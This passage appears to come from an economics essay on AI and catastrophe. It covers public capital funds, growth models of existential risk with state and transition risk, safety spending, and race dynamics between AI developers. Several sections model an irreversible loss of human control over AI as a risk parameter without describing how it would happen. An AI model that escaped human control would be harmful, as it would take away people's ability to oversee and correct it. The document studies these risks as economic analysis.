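Both societies could afford the relief, which would take 5.7% of the remaining income under concentrated ownership and 3.4% with the fund. But the society with concentrated ownership has to agree on a new tax or borrow while ten households wait with no income. With the fund, those households already have $20,000 each. If capital earns 5% a year, the fund is worth $40 million, so the government could pay for all the relief by selling less than 1% of it.

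The fund would help much less if the shock stopped a service. If an AI system that all the hospitals shared failed for a week, patients could not use their dividends to buy treatment, because no hospital could provide it. Both societies would need a working backup. Once the system worked again, the fund could pay for the backlog of operations or support people who had missed work.

A fall in profits would also weaken the fund's advantage. If income from capital halved in the same year, raising every household to $50,000 would cost $600,000 in both societies. The poorest households, those without jobs, would still be better off with the fund because they would have $10,000 instead of nothing. But the fund's assets would probably have lost value too, unless they were invested widely, as Norway's are.

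To build such a fund from savings, a society that saved 5% of its income each year and earned a 5% return would need 33 years to reach the example's $400,000 per household, even if it paid no dividends in the meantime. Taking shares in AI companies directly would be faster. Imas favours public funds, such as those of Alaska and the United Arab Emirates, because they give people part of the income from capital without discouraging investment the way a tax on AI companies would. But investors may react much as they would to a tax if the government takes the shares without paying. If it buys them, it needs the money before the growth has arrived.

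## A growth model of catastrophes that allow no recovery

Survivors of an earthquake, a pandemic or a financial crash can draw on savings and rebuild, but human extinction would leave nobody for public funds or spare hospitals to help. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh shows the difference with a standard welfare formula that adds up the wellbeing of all future years, each multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A war lowers wellbeing for some years, but extinction sets every later year to zero. A permanent loss of human control over AI could be just as final, and growth can help against such catastrophes only by making them less likely.

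The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argue that faster growth often makes a catastrophe that allows no recovery less likely. The argument began with Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), which suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. The two rebuilt the model under the same title (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) and revised it again in December 2025 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025).

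### Time spent in danger

The model starts from the hazard rate, the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, and

probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

For example, 40 years at 1% a year add up to a cumulative risk of 0.4, which gives a 67% chance of survival.

In the simplest version, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Technology passes through each level once on its way up, so the risk at any level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time spent there. The time spent at a level is shorter when technology advances faster. The sum over time can therefore become a sum over levels of technology:

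cumulative risk = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The term d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. Doubling it halves the risk at every level of technology. People living through the acceleration would leave the more dangerous technologies behind sooner, though they might think it made them less safe because they would also reach those technologies sooner.

Stopping technological growth is the worst choice in this version of the model. If technology stays forever at a level with a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of surviving is 37% over one century and less than 1% over five. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a setback that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

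All this assumes that sufficiently advanced technology is safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, cumulative risk is usually infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can't make a certain event more likely. It can still bring the event forward, which would matter to most people. A world that stays at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that advances quickly to a permanent 1% lasts about 100.

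### Danger from moving fast

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, the danger of having a technology, from transition risk, the danger of developing it. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because they are dangerous every year that they exist. Training an AI model more powerful than any before it poses a transition risk because nobody knows how it will behave, no matter how long the previous model was in use.

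Transition risk can rise with the speed of progress. If the yearly hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, the risk of passing through a given stage is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1, because a faster passage takes less time. Suppose a dangerous stage would last 40 years at a hazard rate of 1% a year, but progress through it doubles in speed.

| | Years in the stage | Hazard per year | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
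|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 67% |
| Double speed, hazard unchanged (ζ = 0) | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Double speed, hazard rises in proportion (ζ = 1) | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 67% |
| Double speed, hazard rises with the square (ζ = 2) | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 45% |

Speed doesn't change the total risk when ζ is 1. This would be the case if each new technology were like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a comparison Jones has used. Pulling the trigger twice in one year is no more dangerous than pulling it once a year for two years, although stopping altogether would be safer. If AI companies released new models so quickly that testers had to hurry, ζ could be 2, because there would be more releases each year and each would be more dangerous.

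Real progress probably involves both state risk and transition risk. Suppose that at the original speed, 0.8 percentage points of the 1% hazard are state risk and the other 0.2 are transition risk that rises with the square of speed.

| Speed | Years in the stage | Hazard per year | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 80 | 0.85% | 51% |
| Original | 40 | 1% | 67% |
| Double | 20 | 1.6% | 73% |
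| Four times | 10 | 4% | 67% |
| Eight times | 5 | 13.6% | 51% |

The safest speed is twice the original. Below it, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. Above it, they have to choose.

The main change in the December 2025 version is its focus on this safest speed. The 2024 draft argued that a broad acceleration of technology usually makes survival more likely, and it called the supposed conflict between growth and survival "typically illusory". The 2025 abstract says instead that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that growth and safety don't conflict below that rate. A passage from the new version, quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), explains that transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

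The new claim is more cautious and easier to defend, but it doesn't establish whether growth from AI would be too fast. If the split in the example were reversed, with 0.2 points of state risk and 0.8 of transition risk, the safest speed would be half the original speed. Nobody has measured the split for AI. In some forecasts, AI raises growth to several times its present rate, which could push the economy past a safe speed even if a modest acceleration would help.

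### Why richer people give up more for safety

So far the model gives no reason to expect that technology will become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one by letting people choose how much to spend on safety. The equations below follow the 2024 draft. Technology at level *A* would allow people to consume *A*, but they actually consume only a share *x* of it:

*C* = *A* × *x*

They give up the rest to reduce the danger, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

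δ = *k* × *A*^*a* × *x*^*b*

where *k* is a constant. More technology raises the hazard, and more sacrifice lowers it. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard when people spend all the gains on themselves. If they keep their consumption the same and spend all the gains on safety, *x* halves and the hazard halves too.

How people divide the gains depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 2, the wellbeing from consuming *C* is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* = 1 is the level at which life is only just worth living. Going from 2 to 4 raises wellbeing from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 8 to 16 raises it only from about 0.88 to 0.94. Rich people therefore gain little from another doubling compared with what they would lose by dying.

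A well-informed planner cuts consumption until a further 1% cut would cost as much wellbeing as it saves by reducing the danger. The cost is proportional to *C*^(1 − γ). The benefit is proportional to *b* × δ × *v*, where *v* is the value that the planner places on the future. Setting them equal gives

δ = *C*^(1 − γ) ÷ (*b* × *v*)

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so *v* approaches one too. Once *v* is near its ceiling, the hazard rate falls whenever consumption rises. If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption halves the hazard rate.

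In a poor society, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because consumption is still too valuable relative to the future. The hazard therefore rises with technology, and it begins to fall once people are rich enough to give up some consumption for safety. Kellenberg and Mobarak found a similar rise and fall in data on the risk from floods and windstorms, whereas the pattern here follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, faster growth brings the safer period sooner. The prospect of a richer future can also make people more careful now, because they have more to lose.

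### How fast the danger has to fall

The hazard rate has to fall quickly enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite. Three conditions are necessary in this model:

- *b* has to exceed *a*. Otherwise people can't reduce the hazard as technology advances even if they stop consuming more.
- γ has to exceed 1. If it equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, so the years from 100 to 200 add as much risk as those from 200 to 400, and the total never stops growing.
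- Technology has to keep advancing fast enough. Exponential growth at any positive rate is enough, but growth that slows down too much is not.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic studies that put γ above 1, and use 1.5 in their simulation. They set *a* to 1, *b* to 2 and technology growth to 2% a year. They choose the constant *k* so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, the rate the economist Nicholas Stern used in work on climate change. With these values, the hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%.

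With these values, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year in the long run, although technology would allow 2%. The hazard rate falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

In the simulation, a sudden leap that takes technology ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten years with a hazard rate of a little over 0.1% a year. Cutting the hazard rate by a tenth in every future year would raise the chance of survival by about three points. If the simulation is roughly right, growth helps, but a modest, lasting improvement in safety can help more.

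A planner can also offset part of the danger from speed. In the earlier example with ζ = 2, doubling the speed reduced the chance of survival to 45%. With *b* = 2 and γ = 1.5, a planner who is already spending on safety can raise that chance to about 77% by responding optimally to the faster pace, if the value of the future stays the same. But people would have to consume about 43% less at each level of technology, which is hard to imagine in practice. By comparison, Leigh cites Jones's estimate that limiting deaths from Covid-19 was worth spending around 4% of GDP.

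That calculation also assumes that one safety effort covers every risky experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this reasonable for wastewater testing, which detects a new disease equally well no matter how many laboratories could have released it. The assumption doesn't hold for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

### Safety that takes its own time

Faster technology helps in the model partly because safety comes faster too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. Suppose that policies and safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, so that

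hazard rate = *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)²

If *A* stays at 1, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If *A* grows with the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival falls to 14%. If *A* grows faster than 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. Growth only does harm in this case, since the world would eventually become safe without it.

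AI-driven growth could resemble this case, because elections, court cases and treaties can delay safeguards however fast AI improves. If the dangerous stage lasts until countries have working inspectors and agreements, and these take 40 years regardless of technological progress, then faster progress doesn't shorten it. If more advanced technology also doubles the hazard rate to 2% a year, the chance of surviving the stage falls from 67% to 45%.

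The general result applies only when every kind of technology speeds up together, so it doesn't rule out delaying a dangerous technology while its safeguards catch up. Strict regulation is one of the main ways that growth makes the world safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and they stress that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a delay for a single AI company. In the scenario, the company takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control on the way. This and most of the other numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show how the parts of the problem affect one another but don't predict how large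 the danger is.

In this growth model, an ordinary pause temporarily stops the danger of building stronger AI models, but models already in use can still cause harm. Gan therefore has the company put all its computing power into safety research during the pause, then resume its original schedule for making models more capable. Computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. This growth leaves more computing power for safety research, but only because the company waits.

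The company must keep the monthly risk within a set limit and delay by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not overtake it. The most powerful model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all the computing power devoted to it, that takes about 17 months. In the least favourable case in which Gan's method can still meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, but if it is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

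### Rivals who take risks at any income

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a planner who weighs safety against consumption. For a government in an arms race, the tradeoff is between safety and the risk of losing to a rival. Such a government doesn't necessarily become more careful as it grows richer, because it may fear that the rival will take its wealth or freedom.

Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, losing it at 40 and catastrophe at 0. If it and its rival both race, each is equally likely to win and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, the rival wins and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Racing is then worth 70 × 0.85 = 59.5 on average, while pausing is worth 40 × 0.9 = 36. Pausing would be the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeded about 49%. But if losing were worth 95, for example because the rival had credibly promised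 to share the benefits, pausing would be slightly better even at 15%. A country's caution may therefore depend more on what it expects from its rival than on how rich it is.

Companies can face the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When the same resources are spread over more firms, they all put more into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Extra wealth alone doesn't ensure more safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer or more dangerous depending on whether the market is above or below that size.

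Races are not inevitable, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares the choices of a leading and a trailing country and finds that if the danger is high enough, pausing is in a country's own interest even while its rival races. In some cases the leader would pause while the trailing country kept going, but the leader's advantage would last only a limited time. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) scenario, a leader that pauses alone for safety research loses its lead after about 12 months. That figure is mostly an assumption, since the model is set up so that the rival catches up in a year, but the scenario shows why long pauses would need an agreement.

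A planner may also be unable to control everyone who could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to an earlier version of the model, according to *Summary*, a digest of his *High risk, low reward*. That version made risk depend on consumption, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 draft addresses this by having technology raise the hazard directly. But it still assumes that people can bring the hazard as close to zero as they like if they give up enough consumption. This is plausible when the hazard comes from a laboratory that the government can close, but less so when it comes from a terrorist. Leigh notes that researchers built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they ordered for about $100,000. As incomes rise and such methods get cheaper, more people could afford to misuse them.

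### A planner who misjudges the danger

Growth also does less for safety if people underestimate the danger. Leigh warns that a society could choose a path that looks efficient given the estimated risk but is much worse given the true risk.

In the model, underestimating the danger can substantially reduce the chance of survival. Suppose a well-informed planner would keep the hazard rate at 1% during the 40-year stage, with *b* equal to 2 and γ equal to 1.5. A planner who believes the danger is half as great would let people consume about 32% more. The true hazard rate would then be about 1.74%, and the chance of surviving the stage would fall from 67% to 50%. This planner would also start spending on safety too late.

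A constant error of this kind doesn't prevent the hazard from eventually falling as people get richer. An error that grows with technology could be much worse, because society would then be least prepared for the most powerful systems. Estimates of the danger from AI are uncertain enough to allow large errors. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2025, which asked about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

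There are also signs that countries spend too little even on the dangers they know about. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, about 0.06% of the world's consumption, would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least a twentieth. If the estimate is even roughly right, the world could already afford much more safety than it buys, just as rich countries could have afforded masks before 2020. This underspending weakens the assumption that further growth would automatically increase spending on safety.

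### How much risk growth is worth

Even if faster growth sometimes makes people safer, they may also have to decide whether to accept extra danger for higher incomes. Jones studied this choice for AI in a 2024 paper. According to *AI acceleration* in Faster, please!, the paper concluded that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, but longer lives could.

The reason is again the falling value of extra consumption. If γ is 2 and people consume ten times as much as they need for life to be worth living, their wellbeing is 0.9. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 1, so they should refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of extinction. If γ is 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, and the same people should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for ten times their current consumption.

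Longer lives are different because each extra year can be as good as the last. If AI doubled people's remaining years without changing their income, a purely selfish person could accept up to a 50% chance of death in return, whatever the value of γ. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept only a much lower risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

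In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about risk and income. They study a world in which advanced AI does not reduce existential risk, so that risk rises with consumption. When their equivalent of γ is above 1, people should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. When it is 1 or below, people should tolerate more, and how much they should tolerate depends more strongly on how fast the economy grows.

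So γ above 1 supports both sides of the debate about growth. It makes rich people willing to pay for safety, which long-term survival requires in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but it also makes further riches a poor reason to accept danger. Both conclusions can hold if growth is safe at a moderate speed and becomes dangerous beyond it. Growiec and Prettner's pessimism about faster growth depends on leaving out the safety spending that Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on for their optimism.

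Jones later asked how much such spending is justified, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). The calculation is based on how much people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying implicitly values their life at $10 million. If AI posed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, removing that risk would be worth $10,000 a year to that person. If the available measures removed a fifth of the risk, they would be worth $2,000 a year, or about 2% of an income of $90,000. According to Leigh, some of Jones's calculations justify spending 1% of GDP a year without placing any value on future generations, and the main calculation of this kind justifies more than 8%.

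Leigh proposes treating this spending as investment in "survival capital", meaning the institutions, monitoring systems, norms, backups, scientific safeguards and international agreements that make an irreversible collapse less likely. Like machines or education, survival capital takes time to build and can serve for years, but unlike machines it may add nothing to measured output. Measured growth from AI could therefore be strong while survival capital fell behind. Leigh argues that a society that doubles both its GDP and its risk of extinction is much worse off than its national accounts suggest.

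Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and is proportional to dangerous capability divided by survival capital. If both grow at the same rate, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%. If survival capital grows about one percentage point a year faster than dangerous capability, the hazard falls by about 1% a year. It then adds up to about 0.1 over all future years, which gives about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely.
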